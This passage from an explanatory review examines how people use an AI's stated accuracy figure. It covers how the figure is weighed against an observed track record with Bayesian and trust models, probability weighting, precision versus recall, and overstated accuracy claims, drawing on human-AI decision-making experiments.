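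A figure can also help people choose between AIs, even if they can't tell which individual answers are right. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random half of disagreements scores 70 with the 80% AI and 57.5 with the 55% AI, so choosing the better AI adds 12.5 points.

A single accuracy figure could also improve discernment, even though it doesn't show which of the AI's answers are wrong. People are surer of some of their own answers than of others, and they can compare their confidence with the figure to decide which answers to keep. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of being right on 10 cases, 70% on 30 and 50% on the other 60, which averages 60%. If the AI's accuracy is 80% on every kind of case, this person should keep only the first 10 answers and follow the AI on the rest, for an expected 81 correct answers out of 100. If its accuracy is 60%, they should keep the first 40,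 for an expected 66. Using either AI's cut-off with the other would lose three correct answers on average.

Cohen and colleagues' students behaved partly like this. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most sure. Nobody knows whether the 76% figure affected how unsure they had to be before they switched. The method also depends on people being right more often when they feel sure, and the loan results give reason to doubt that on hard tasks.

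Relying more on an AI also does harm, which may not show up in average accuracy. A person who always switches to the 80% accurate AI's answer replaces wrong answers with right ones in 32 cases and right answers with wrong ones in 12. If the person's errors are mostly false alarms and the AI's are mostly missed cancers, the 12 may matter more than the 32. Switching does more harm than good overall if losing a right answer does, on average, over 2.7 times as much harm as gaining one does good.

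### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to see either no figure or the AI's true accuracy. Half would work with an AI clearly better than they are, and half with one clearly worse. Within each half, everyone would see the same cases and the same advice, without feedback. Before seeing the advice on each case, they would give their own answer and say how sure they were of it.

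The researchers would then compare how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer with how often they switch to wrong advice after a correct one. If the third view is right, the figure will move both rates up or down by about the same amount. If the figure helps people choose when to take the advice, the gap between the rates will widen. The confidence ratings would show whether any improvement came from people using the figure as a cut-off.

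Such a trial would have to be large. If the AI is 80% accurate and a person is right 60% of the time, the person will start with a correct answer and then receive wrong advice in only about five of 40 cases. Detecting a five-point change with 80% probability would take roughly 700 people per group if individual rates have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points, similar to the spread in switching among the speed-dating participants. The loan study had about 90 people per group, with between one and two such cases per person.

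The trial should also include a group that sees the AI's confidence in each answer. If that group is no better than the others at choosing when to rely on the AI, people may have no way to spot the AI's mistakes in this task, and it would prove little that an overall accuracy figure didn't help either.

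## How people weigh a claim against a short track record

A user might read that an AI is 90% accurate and then see it get 16 of 20 cases right, or 80%. How much these 20 cases should change the user's mind depends on how often a 90% accurate AI would score that low by chance, and on how well the test behind the 90% represents the user's own cases.

### What 20 cases can show

If the AI has the same chance of being right on every case, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each score. A 90% accurate AI gets 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. It gets 11 or fewer right about 0.006% of the time, or once in 17,000 blocks of 20. For each observed score, the table shows the chance of a score at least that far from the stated accuracy in the same direction.

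| Stated accuracy | 11 of 20 (55%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 13% | 39% | 12% |

A score of 80% therefore hardly contradicts a claim of 90% accuracy, but a score of 55% refutes it, at least for the kind of case this user has. A perfect score refutes a claim of 60% just as firmly.

A shorter record is much weaker evidence of an AI's accuracy. An AI that is 90% accurate gets two or more of its first five cases wrong about 8% of the time. Yin and colleagues warn that people may distrust an accurate model after such a poor start, and want designers to show how uncertain accuracy estimates are when they are based on only a few cases.

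### Counting the claim as earlier cases

A simple Bayesian model combines the two figures by treating the claim as a record of *n* earlier cases. After 20 cases of their own, the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy is

belief = (*n* × stated accuracy + number correct) / (*n* + 20).

With *n* = 20, a claim of 90% accuracy counts as 18 correct answers out of 20. If the AI then gets 16 out of 20 right, the combined estimate is 34/40, or 85%.

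The right *n* is usually much smaller than the number of cases in the developer's test set, because the user can't be sure that their own cases are like the test cases. If they were just like the 500 held-out cases in the speed-dating study, *n* would be 500, and a score of 55% on 20 cases would lower a belief of 90% only to 89%. Suppose instead that the user expects the accuracy on their own cases to typically differ from the stated accuracy *a* by σ (a standard deviation). Then *n* is *a*(1 − *a*)/σ² − 1. For a claim of 90% and a typical difference of ten points, this is 0.09/0.01 − 1 = 8, so the user's own 20 cases should count two and a half times as much as the claim.

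Rechkemmer and Yin describe their participants' heavy reliance on a score from so few cases as potentially irrational, but the model suggests it may be reasonable. In their data, each point of observed accuracy changed switching about three times as much as each point of stated accuracy, which corresponds to an *n* of about 7. In the first speed-dating experiment, the gaps in switching between groups shrank by a little over half after feedback, which corresponds to an *n* of about 18. Both estimates are rough because they assume that switching rises in proportion to belief. Neither value of *n* is unreasonable for someone who doesn't know how the researchers chose the cases.

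### How far reported beliefs move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared this kind of model with people's stated beliefs. The 240 participants used a simulated assistant for ten cases each of grammar checking (30% accurate), travel planning (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). They weren't told how accurate it was, so their own opening estimate took the place of the claim.

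To find each person's *n*, the researchers asked what the person would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. In the model, these two beliefs differ by 1/(*n* + 1). Someone who currently believes 70%, and would move to 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one, is treating the 70% as if it were based on nine earlier cases.

Participants then saw the correct answer after every case and could revise their estimates. On average, they moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own *n* implied. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of the reported estimates did not change. The rest changed by about as much as the model predicts. The researchers caution that this doesn't show near-Bayesian learning, because it leaves out every estimate that stayed the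 same, and an unchanged number may hide a small change of mind, rounding or inattention. People were more likely to revise their estimate when the result was further from what they expected.

Experience with one task also affected people's initial expectations for the next, much as a stated accuracy claim would. For every additional ten points in a person's final estimate of the AI's accuracy on one task, their first estimate on the next was about three points higher, although the tasks had little in common.

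### Why a claim might matter only after a good score

In the simple model, the score doesn't change the gap between the beliefs that two claims produce. With *n* = 20, claims of 60% and 90% start 30 points apart and lead to beliefs 15 points apart, whether the AI gets 11 cases right or 19, because the number correct adds the same amount to both beliefs. In the 2022 experiment, however, the claim raised switching after a score of 95% and had almost no effect after a score of 55%. Converting the beliefs into the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement doesn't explain this difference either. For a person who is right 53.6% of the time, as participants were in the first half, the gap becomes 16 points after the lower score and 17 after the higher one.

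One possible reason is that people count failures more heavily than successes, and models of trust in robots allow for this. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), trust follows a Beta distribution, whose average is α/(α + β). Successes add to α and failures to β, each with its own weight. The simple model above is the special case in which both weights are 1 and the starting values come from the claim. If each failure counts three times as much as a success, beliefs after claims of 60% and 90% differ by about 10 points when 11 answers are correct and 14 points when 19 are. That change is in the right direction but much too small.

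People might also stop believing a claim once the observed score contradicts it. Someone who reads "90%" and then sees 55% may conclude that the figure was false or described other cases. They would then rely on the score alone, just like someone who had read "60%". By the same logic, people should ignore a claim of 60% after seeing a perfect score, but in the second speed-dating experiment the stated figure still had a clear effect after such a score. This explanation therefore works only if people distrust exaggerated claims more than understated ones, which is plausible because sellers have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

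If a bad score destroyed the claim's credibility, the claim should also stop affecting what people believe. Rechkemmer and Yin found that the claim's effect on switching and on trust ratings depended on the score (p < 0.001 for both). They found no evidence of this dependence for participants' estimates of the chance that each prediction was correct (p = 0.728). With about 1,200 participants, the test would almost certainly have detected a complete loss of the claim's effect on these estimates after a bad score, but it could easily have missed a halving of that effect.

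However, the estimates are an imperfect guide to people's beliefs about the model as a whole, because participants were judging single predictions and could see the model's confidence. In the first half, among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, estimates differed by only 2.7 points between groups given claimed accuracies 30 points apart.

### A threshold for switching

If people switch only when their belief passes a threshold, the claim could still affect their belief but no longer affect their behaviour. After a bad score, a claim of 90% would raise belief, but not past the threshold. The table applies the simple model to the four combinations of claim and score in the 2022 experiment. The last column is a rough reconstruction from the reported effects, in standard deviations, and assumes groups of equal size and spread.

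| Claim | Score | Belief if *n* = 20 | Belief if *n* = 7 | Switching compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 56% | – |
| 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 64% | About the same |
| 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 86% | 0.55 higher |
| 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 94% | 0.95 higher |

With *n* = 20, the threshold explanation is strained, because switching would have to stay flat while belief rose by 15 points and then jump by half a standard deviation over the next five. With *n* = 7, switching stays flat while belief is between 56% and 64% and climbs from there, as we would expect if few people will give up their own answer for an AI that they think is right less than about two thirds of the time. The threshold explanation therefore works best if people give the claim little weight, as the switching data suggest.

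*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also suggests that a change in belief need not change behaviour. In the study, an AI advised participants on whether people in images were over 21. An information treatment changed participants' beliefs about the accuracy of the AI's "over 21" answers, but did not meaningfully change how they revised their own judgments after the advice.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

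A sensible threshold depends on how often one is right without help. The feedback screen in the speed-dating experiments showed participants their own score next to the model's, and Yin and colleagues used this to explore how people had changed their reliance. They compared three rules:

| Rule | People rely on the model more if |
|---|---|
| Stated versus observed | its score is higher than its stated accuracy |
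| Self versus stated | its stated accuracy is higher than their own score |
| Self versus observed | its score is higher than their own score |

The analysis used the first two experiments, in which about half of the participants worked through the two sets of cases in the opposite order. Differences between the sets should therefore roughly cancel out in a comparison of reliance before and after feedback.

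In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose significantly in all ten groups, including those who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then seen it score 80%. A 95% accurate model would score that low only 1.6% of the time, so if people had simply compared the score with the claim, these groups should have relied on the model less. The comparison may still have had some effect. Switching also rose in all ten groups, but the three in which the rise was not clearly significant had all read a claim of 90% or 95%.

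It was harder to tell whether people compared themselves with the claim or with the model's score. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so the researchers looked at the 176 people whose own score fell between the claim and the model's score. One of them might have read that the model was 60% accurate, scored 70% and seen the model score 80%. These people should have relied on the model less if they compared themselves with the claim, and more if they compared themselves with its score.

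| Group | People | Change in agreement (points) | Change in switching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no bonus | 75 | +3.5 (p = 0.014) | +15 (p = 0.0002) |
| 60%, bonus | 71 | +0.5 (p = 0.72) | +11 (p = 0.006) |
| 70%, no bonus | 14 | +3.2 (p = 0.38) | +23 (p = 0.30) |
| 70%, bonus | 16 | +5.0 (p = 0.037) | +22 (p = 0.07) |

All eight changes in reliance were increases, though only half were significant. This counts against the idea that people compared their own accuracy with the claimed accuracy, and it fits the idea that they compared it with the model's score. But reliance also rose in every other group, and practice or tiredness alone could have produced similar results. The first experiment also could not show whether people who beat the model would rely on it less, because too few people did.

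The second experiment produced an exception. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate, seen it score 55% and scored even lower themselves should have relied on it more. Their agreement rose by 1.7 points, their switching fell by 1.2 points and their trust rating fell by about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, but none of these changes was significant. Yin and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the model's claimed accuracy and its score can weaken the effect of comparing that score with one's own. These people also had little reason to change, since someone with 10 correct answers had got only one fewer right than the model.

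The feedback screen showed people their own accuracy as well as the model's, which could explain both results. People who had expected to do well may have been affected more by learning that they got only 12 of 20 cases right than by learning that a model with a stated accuracy of 95% had scored 80%. They could then rely on the model more even though they thought less of it, because their opinion of themselves had fallen further. When the model scored 55%, their opinion of it could have fallen enough to offset their lower opinion of themselves.

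Biswas and colleagues had participants choose in each case whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Ten more points of belief in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and ten more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The effect of self-confidence fits the finding that people who overrate their own skill rely less on AI.

### Trust that moves in steps

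Some formal models replace a continuous belief with a few levels of trust. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a person is always in one of several states that researchers can't observe directly. The model gives the chance of starting in each state, the chance of moving to a different state after each case, and the chance of accepting the AI's advice in each state.

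The researchers fitted the model to data from 245 people who judged whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, and participants learned after each case whether their decision had been correct. The three-state version fitted best among those with two to six states, and the researchers labelled its states low, medium and high trust.

The hidden Markov model predicted people's decisions better than a cost-benefit model, in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its record and weigh the expected gains and losses. But the hidden Markov model also used information about each person and each case that the cost-benefit model did not have, so its better predictions don't show that trust moves in steps. Another model, in which trust varied continuously, sometimes did as well at predicting how many people would follow the AI, though it was worse at predicting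 individuals' decisions.

In the fitted model, trust was less likely to fall after a person accepted a correct answer than after they accepted a wrong one, but overall it was no more likely to rise. If trust works this way, a claim could matter more after a good record than after a bad one. People who start with high trust because of an impressive figure would keep it as long as the AI did well, while people who start with less would not automatically catch up. This is only a conjecture for the speed-dating results, because those participants never learned which answers were right, and Li and colleagues' model may not apply without immediate feedback.

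Their participants also received no claim about accuracy. Researchers could add such a claim to the model in two places. If it affects only the starting state, its influence should fade as people see more cases. If it also affects how people move between states, it could change how they react to each mistake, for example by making an error look like bad luck.

A single model may not fit everyone. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers", and its model predicted some types better than others. If a claim influenced one type but not another, an average *n* would not describe either type accurately.

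### Reading the odds and sampling them

A user can learn how accurate an AI is by reading a stated figure or by watching it case by case. Psychologists who study choices between gambles have found that people who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn the odds by sampling tend to give them too little. Researchers call this difference the *description–experience gap*.

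Small samples are part of the reason. An AI that is 95% accurate makes one mistake in 20 cases on average, but 36% of users will see none in that many cases, and only 26% will see two or more. Over ten cases, 60% will see none. Most people who have used a very accurate AI only briefly have therefore seen few or no mistakes, and they may rely on it more than someone who has only read "95%".

Users may trust an AI too much before they have seen it make a mistake and too little just afterward, so the sharp drop in trust after a visible failure doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding.

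This gap can't explain why the score mattered more than the claim in the speed-dating experiments, because participants received both as percentages.

### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could test whether a bad score destroys the claim's credibility or people have a threshold for switching, by measuring what they believe about the model's overall accuracy. Participants would read a claim of 60% or 90%, work through 20 cases and see the model score 55% or 95%. They would then estimate how many of the next 20 cases the model would get right, and how many they would get right themselves. Everyone would then work through the same 20 new cases with the same advice. If a bad score destroys the claim's credibility, participants who saw one should expect the same accuracy from the model whichever claim they read. If people have a threshold, the claim should still affect the accuracy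 they expect, even though it doesn't affect whether they switch.

The researchers could also try to move the threshold by giving some participants a harder first set, on which they were right on perhaps 8 of 20 cases while the model's score stayed the same. If people compare the model with themselves, these participants should be more willing to switch, and a claim of 90% might then affect them even after the model scored 55%. If people no longer believe the claim, doing worse themselves should not make them believe it again. To test whether suspected exaggeration matters, the researchers could tell some people that the claim came from the seller and others that it came from an independent tester. A further group that saw no scores would show how much reliance rises through practice alone.

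The belief measure would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction half as large as the one in Rechkemmer and Yin's switching data. That is nearly 800 people in each of the four combinations of claim and score.

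## How people read an accuracy percentage

People often follow an accurate AI less than they should, as the loan participants did. One possible reason is that they misread the figure and give a stated accuracy of 90% less weight than a 90% chance deserves.

### The probability weighting function

Psychologists who study gambles have found that people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. They describe this with a *probability weighting function*, which converts a stated probability *p* into the weight *w*(*p*) that it gets in a decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used the form

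*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further γ falls below 1, the flatter the curve becomes in the middle. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gambles over gains, which gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 95% | 79% |

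On this curve, people would weight a stated accuracy of 90% as if it were 71%, and a stated accuracy of 10% as if it were nearly twice as high. They would give too much weight to accuracies below about one third and too little to those above it.

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) applied the idea to stated AI accuracy in two experiments, one with 91 people and 24 choices and the other with 20 people and 174 questions. People undervalued high accuracy and overvalued low accuracy, but they did so less when they were given the figure than when they weren't. Stating an AI's accuracy therefore seems to help people judge it.

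The evidence on people who weren't shown an accuracy figure comes from Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022), in *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*. They reanalysed data on assistive interfaces, which offer suggestions or adjust what the user enters, and found that people overused bad assistance and underused good assistance. The bias was smaller in the later experiments, where people were shown a figure, but the participants and task were also different, so the figure may not be the reason.

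People who are given no accuracy figure may also show this pattern without misreading any probability. They have to learn the accuracy from a few cases, and a sensible learner keeps some of their initial expectation. By the formula in the previous section, someone who initially expects 60% accuracy, and gives that expectation the weight of ten cases, will estimate 80% after watching a 90% accurate AI for 20 typical cases, and 40% after watching a 30% accurate AI for 20 typical cases. They undervalue the good AI and overvalue the bad one because they have seen too few cases of either.

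The samples are also small. Asking 20 people many questions can measure each of them precisely, but it gives a less precise picture of people in general. The 95% confidence interval for the average of any personal trait, such as γ, extends almost half a standard deviation in each direction with 20 people, and about a fifth with 91.

### When a distorted reading changes the decision

Kamada and colleagues used investment gambles, but most AI advice concerns cases that people also judge for themselves. In a gamble, a distorted probability can easily change what someone chooses. A 90% chance of winning $10 is worth $9 on average, but someone who treats it as a 71% chance might prefer a guaranteed $8.

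People deciding whether to take an AI's advice compare the chance that the AI is right with the chance that they are. If they distort both chances in the same way, the larger one still looks larger, so they make the same choice they would have made without the distortion. For example, someone who is 70% sure of their own answer should switch to the answer of a 90% accurate AI, and will still want to if the two chances feel like 53% and 71%. Probability weighting would cause under-reliance here only if people discounted the AI's stated accuracy more than their own confidence. This is possible, since the accuracy is a printed number and the confidence is a feeling, but experiments with gambles can't show whether it happens.

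Even a one-sided discount would not explain the loan results by itself. The stated accuracy of 75% would have felt like 57% on Tversky and Kahneman's curve. People in the pilot were right only 43% of the time without help, so participants who knew their own accuracy would still have had good reason to follow the system.

The curve also can't explain why people follow poor advice on yes-or-no questions. It shows people overweighting only chances below about a third, and no useful AI is that inaccurate on a question with two answers. At 50%, the curve predicts that people will rely on the advice less than its accuracy justifies. In the hotel-review study, however, people followed the machine more when told it was 50% accurate than when given no accuracy figure.

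### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested another explanation in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

The researchers estimated how participants combined their own impression with the AI's estimate. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave their own impression too much. This overconfidence accounted for almost all of their under-reliance on the AI.

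Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a participant's own evidence, correctly judged, gives it 40%. If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, the odds multiply under Bayes' rule to 4 × 2/3 = 2.67 to 1, or a 73% chance that the statement is true. A participant who overrates their own evidence might think it implies a 15% chance instead of 40%. The combined odds are then 4 × 15/85 = 0.71 to 1, or 41%, and the participant rejects the AI's answer despite reading "80%" correctly.

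These estimates were for individual statements, so the result may not apply to an overall accuracy figure. Agarwal and colleagues also note that earlier work reached the opposite conclusion, that people underrate the AI's information, but their finding agrees with the evidence that people who overestimate their own performance rely less on AI. If overconfidence is the main problem, telling people how accurate they are will help more than rewording the statement of the AI's accuracy.

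### "Correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%"

"Correct 80% of the time" and "incorrect 20% of the time" describe the same accuracy, but the weighting function predicts that people will react to them differently. On the curve above, "correct 80%" feels like a 61% chance of being correct. "Incorrect 20%" feels like a 26% chance of error, which leaves a 74% chance of being correct. If people weight whichever number they read, an AI should seem more accurate when it is described by its error rate.

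Research on product descriptions suggests the opposite. Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people rated minced beef more favourably when the label called it 75% lean than when it called it 25% fat. The favourable word seems to bring good qualities to mind, so people should be more willing to follow an AI described as "correct 80% of the time" than one described as "wrong 20% of the time". The difference in ratings shrank once people had tasted the beef, so the wording of an accuracy figure may matter less after people have used the AI.

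Renaming a number may have less effect than turning it from a success rate into an error rate. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), participants saw a score for the quality of an AI's explanation, labelled either as a specific kind of quality or simply as "AI confidence". The number was the same under either type of label, and participants' accuracy and over-reliance were nearly identical.

### Why matching the percentage is a mistake

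Someone who reads "80% accurate" might decide to follow the AI about 80% of the time. This usually produces worse decisions than following it every time. If people have no opinion of their own and choose at random which advice to reject, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of yes-or-no cases, compared with 80% if they always follow the AI.

The loss is a little smaller for people who form their own answers first, because they don't reject advice that confirms what they already think. The table shows a person who is right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent of the AI's. When they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer at random, just often enough that the share of cases where they end up agreeing with it equals its accuracy.

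| AI's accuracy | Agreement before advice | Switching needed to match | Score when matching | Score when always following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 17% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 55% | 71% | 80% |
| 90% | 58% | 76% | 83% | 90% |
| 95% | 59% | 88% | 91% | 95% |

Agreeing with an AI as often as it is accurate doesn't show that people are using the accuracy figure well. A perfect user would agree with an 80% accurate AI in 80% of cases, by rejecting exactly the 20% of answers that were wrong, but people who switch to its answers at random can also reach 80% agreement.

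Real users are usually much closer to the random case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time, and overriding its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. For each extra percentage point of correct advice participants accepted, they caught 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. Their accuracy still rose, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. It would have stayed level only if they had caught three points less of the wrong advice for each extra point of correct advice they accepted.

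Always following the AI isn't appropriate reliance because, as Raees and Papangelis point out, such users are merely complying with the system. People who can tell when they are likely to be right can do better by following the AI only when their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy.

### What an overall percentage leaves out

People may also understand a percentage but not know what it means for them, because some kinds of error matter more than others. For example, a home alarm might be meant to detect strangers, who are ten of the 1,000 people who enter. If it detects nine of them but also goes off for 99 of the 990 residents and guests, it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, or 90%. Yet when it sounds, there is only about an 8% chance that a stranger is there. An alarm that never sounded would be 99% accurate but would miss all ten strangers.

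*Precision* is the share of the system's alarms that are genuine, here 9/108, or 8%. *Recall* is the share of real events that the system catches, here 9/10, or 90%. Someone who takes "90% accurate" as the chance that an alarm is genuine has confused accuracy with precision.

*How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) studied what levels of precision and recall people find acceptable. The title refers to a system that identified which household appliances were using electricity with 85–90% accuracy. A later version reached 94% after several years of work, but nobody knew whether users needed the improvement.

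The researchers asked 50 people to imagine using several systems with different error rates. One was an electricity monitor and another tracked colleagues' locations at work. The other two were versions of the same home alarm, one of which sent the owner a text message while the other called the police. For each system, participants could see up to 16 scenarios, which combined four levels of precision with four of recall. The scenarios used counts, such as "8 of the 10 times", because earlier research suggested that people reason better with frequencies than with percentages. (Lai and Tan's "5 out of 10" sentence used the same idea.)

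A weighted geometric mean of precision *P* and recall *R* predicted the ratings best:

*P*^α × *R*^(1 − α).

An α above 0.5 means that people care more about precision, and an α below 0.5 means that they care more about recall. Among the participants who rated both alarms, α was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call. With text messages, an alarm that catches every stranger but is false half the time scores 0.75, while one that is never false but misses half the strangers scores 0.67. With police calls, the order reverses, at 0.69 and 0.72. People will accept some unnecessary texts to catch more intruders, but they are less willing to accept unnecessary police calls.

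People were more likely to find a system's accuracy acceptable when its combined score was higher. Each increase of 0.01 raised the odds by about 20%. At that rate, an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 would multiply the odds by about 2.5.

These were hypothetical systems, so Kay and colleagues also asked 22 people about weather forecasts they used. Participants rated their real forecasters more favourably than imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and their ratings depended less on the forecaster's accuracy. People may therefore be stricter about a stated percentage than about the same accuracy in daily life. The researchers knew the forecasters' true accuracy, but participants had only their own impressions of it, which could also explain why accuracy affected their ratings less.

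Neither study measured whether people followed advice. Someone may find an AI's accuracy unacceptable and still follow its advice because nothing better is available. But the results show that people can't judge whether a system is good enough for them from an overall accuracy of 85% alone.

### Whether mathematical knowledge helps

If people misread percentages, those who know more mathematics should use them better. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested 175 adults on 11 questions about mathematics and logic and 11 about machine learning. Self-assessment would have been a poor substitute for these tests, because more people with low machine-learning scores than with medium or high scores called themselves experts.

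Participants then told apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's answer, and others also got four short videos about the AI, which were optional for some and required for others. One video gave the AI's accuracy on that type of image, which ranged from 72% to 93%. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on only half of them, and participants got no feedback during the task.

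Among participants who watched the accuracy videos, the AI's stated accuracy did not correlate with how much they followed it. In the animal task, they may still have understood the figure. Participants were right 58.7% of the time alone, so in a disagreement the AI would be more likely to be right than they were at either end of the stated range. The crowd task gives more reason to think they misunderstood the figure, because they had much more reason to follow a 93% accurate AI than a 72% accurate one. Participants were right 71.9% of the time alone, so by the formula used earlier, the 72% accurate AI would be right in about half of their disagreements and the 93% accurate one in 84%.

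The figure was easy to overlook because it was in one of four videos. Each accuracy level also came with a different set of images, and people may have found some sets harder than others. The lack of correlation is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison in which everyone judges the same cases.

Following the AI made participants less accurate in this experiment because so many of its answers were wrong. Participants accepted about 90% of its correct answers and 71% of its wrong ones. Based on the reported results, their accuracy fell from about 72% without help to about 63% with it on the crowd task, and from about 59% to 56% on the animal task.

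The 19 people who scored high in both mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice significantly better than three of the other four groups. Mathematical knowledge may have mattered at least as much as machine-learning knowledge. Among people with medium machine-learning knowledge who had to watch the videos, those with high mathematics scores resisted wrong advice better than those with low scores. When Suresh and colleagues held mathematical knowledge constant, they found no significant difference between people with low and medium machine-learning knowledge.

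Some wrong answers came with visible warning signs, such as very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two animals. After watching videos that showed the AI's output for the particular case, people with more mathematical knowledge tended to reject these answers more often, while people with less tended to accept them more often. This suggests that knowledge could help people recognize the warning signs, and that the same technical detail could make other people trust a wrong answer more. However, most of the differences were not significant, and the groups were small.

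### Other ways to state accuracy

A reader who sees only "90%" can't tell how much evidence supports the figure. A range would show this. If an AI was right on 450 of 500 test cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 92%. If it was right on 45 of 50, its accuracy is still 90%, but the interval is 79% to 96%. The range accounts only for chance, though, so it would be too narrow for someone whose cases differ from the test cases.

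More precise probabilities don't always help people make better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues compared precise probabilities with a "stoplight" version with only three levels, roughly likely false, uncertain and likely true. Participants did about equally well with both, and significantly worse with no AI information. The three levels also appeared as probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether words or colours would work as well. Participants did better still when the system decided the cases in which the AI was confident and left the rest to them, even if they saw no AI estimate for those.

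Cohen and colleagues found that participants' accuracy on the visual puzzles rose from 24.6% without help to between 53.5% and 60.5% with four kinds of AI support, which did not differ significantly from one another. Participants who saw probabilities recovered from more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw written explanations (37.5% compared with 16.2%), but they accepted less of its correct advice (75.8% compared with 84.2%).

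A single accuracy percentage gives people no benchmark, but a comparison with human accuracy would. Researchers can also ask what benchmark people already have, as *Beyond Predictions* (2025) did in a survey after 40 predictions. It told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, or correct "8 out of 10 times", then asked whether 80% was low, average or high for an AI doing this task and whether the average person could outperform it. Someone who considers 80% low and thinks most people could beat it has a reason to ignore the advice, even if they understand the percentage. However, average human accuracy is only a rough guide, since the user may be much better or worse than average.

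Accuracy figures for each type of case could help people decide which advice to follow. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of one type and 65% of another, the two types are equally common, and the user is right on 75% of both. A user who saw only the overall figure of 80% would follow the AI every time and be right 80% of the time. With separate figures, they could follow it on the first type and trust themselves on the second, and be right 85% of the time. This works only if people can tell which type they are facing and act on the figures. The crowd and animal experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would, since its figures were already specific to each type of image.

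Separate accuracy figures for each task may matter most for AI systems that do many kinds of work. Biswas and colleagues describe a student who uses an AI to correct grammar and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. A single percentage for the whole system would encourage that mistake by implying that skill at one task carries over to the other.

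## What happens when the claim overstates the AI's accuracy

A company might advertise a 75% accurate AI as 90% accurate. One prediction is that customers will rely on it too much until they notice enough errors to realize the claim is false. Another is that the errors will disappoint them, and they will end up relying on the AI less than if the company had advertised its true accuracy.

### Lingering claims and disappointed users

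The simple model that counts a claim as *n* earlier cases supports the first prediction. Once a user has seen *k* cases, a claim of 90% leaves their estimate of the AI's accuracy higher than an honest claim of 75% would have, by

15 × *n*/(*n* + *k*) percentage points.

If *n* is 20, the gap falls from 15 points to 7.5 after 20 cases and 2.5 after 100, but it never drops below zero. The second prediction can be true only if the broken promise itself does harm, perhaps by making the user doubt the seller or judge the AI against what the seller promised.

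Researchers call a mismatch between what people expected and what they got *expectation violation*. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) describes a model from information systems research in which satisfaction with a product depends on the difference between expectation and experience. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) similarly argues that if people misunderstand a signal meant to inspire trust, and something later makes them question the system, their trust may fall much further.

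Testing the two predictions requires groups that see the same performance after an inflated, a correct and an understated claim. For an AI that is right 75% of the time, the predictions reverse the order of the groups:

| Claim | Reliance if the claim lingers | Reliance if disappointment dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Lowest | Highest |
| 75% | Middle | Middle |
| 90% | Highest | Lowest |

A larger fall in trust after an inflated claim doesn't show that users end up trusting the AI less than they would have after a lower claim. In the simple model with *n* = 20, an error on the first case lowers a user's estimate of the AI's accuracy by 4.3 points if it started at 90% and by 3.6 points if it started at 75%, but the user who started at 90% still has the higher estimate.

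Two older results are ambiguous because either prediction allows for a steeper fall in reliance from a higher starting point. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a study in which pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance less after its errors than pilots who didn't know. It also describes a luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann, who labelled identical aids "expert" or "novice". When the aid was 70% reliable, participants followed the "expert" more at first and then reduced their reliance on it.

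### False claims about warehouse automation

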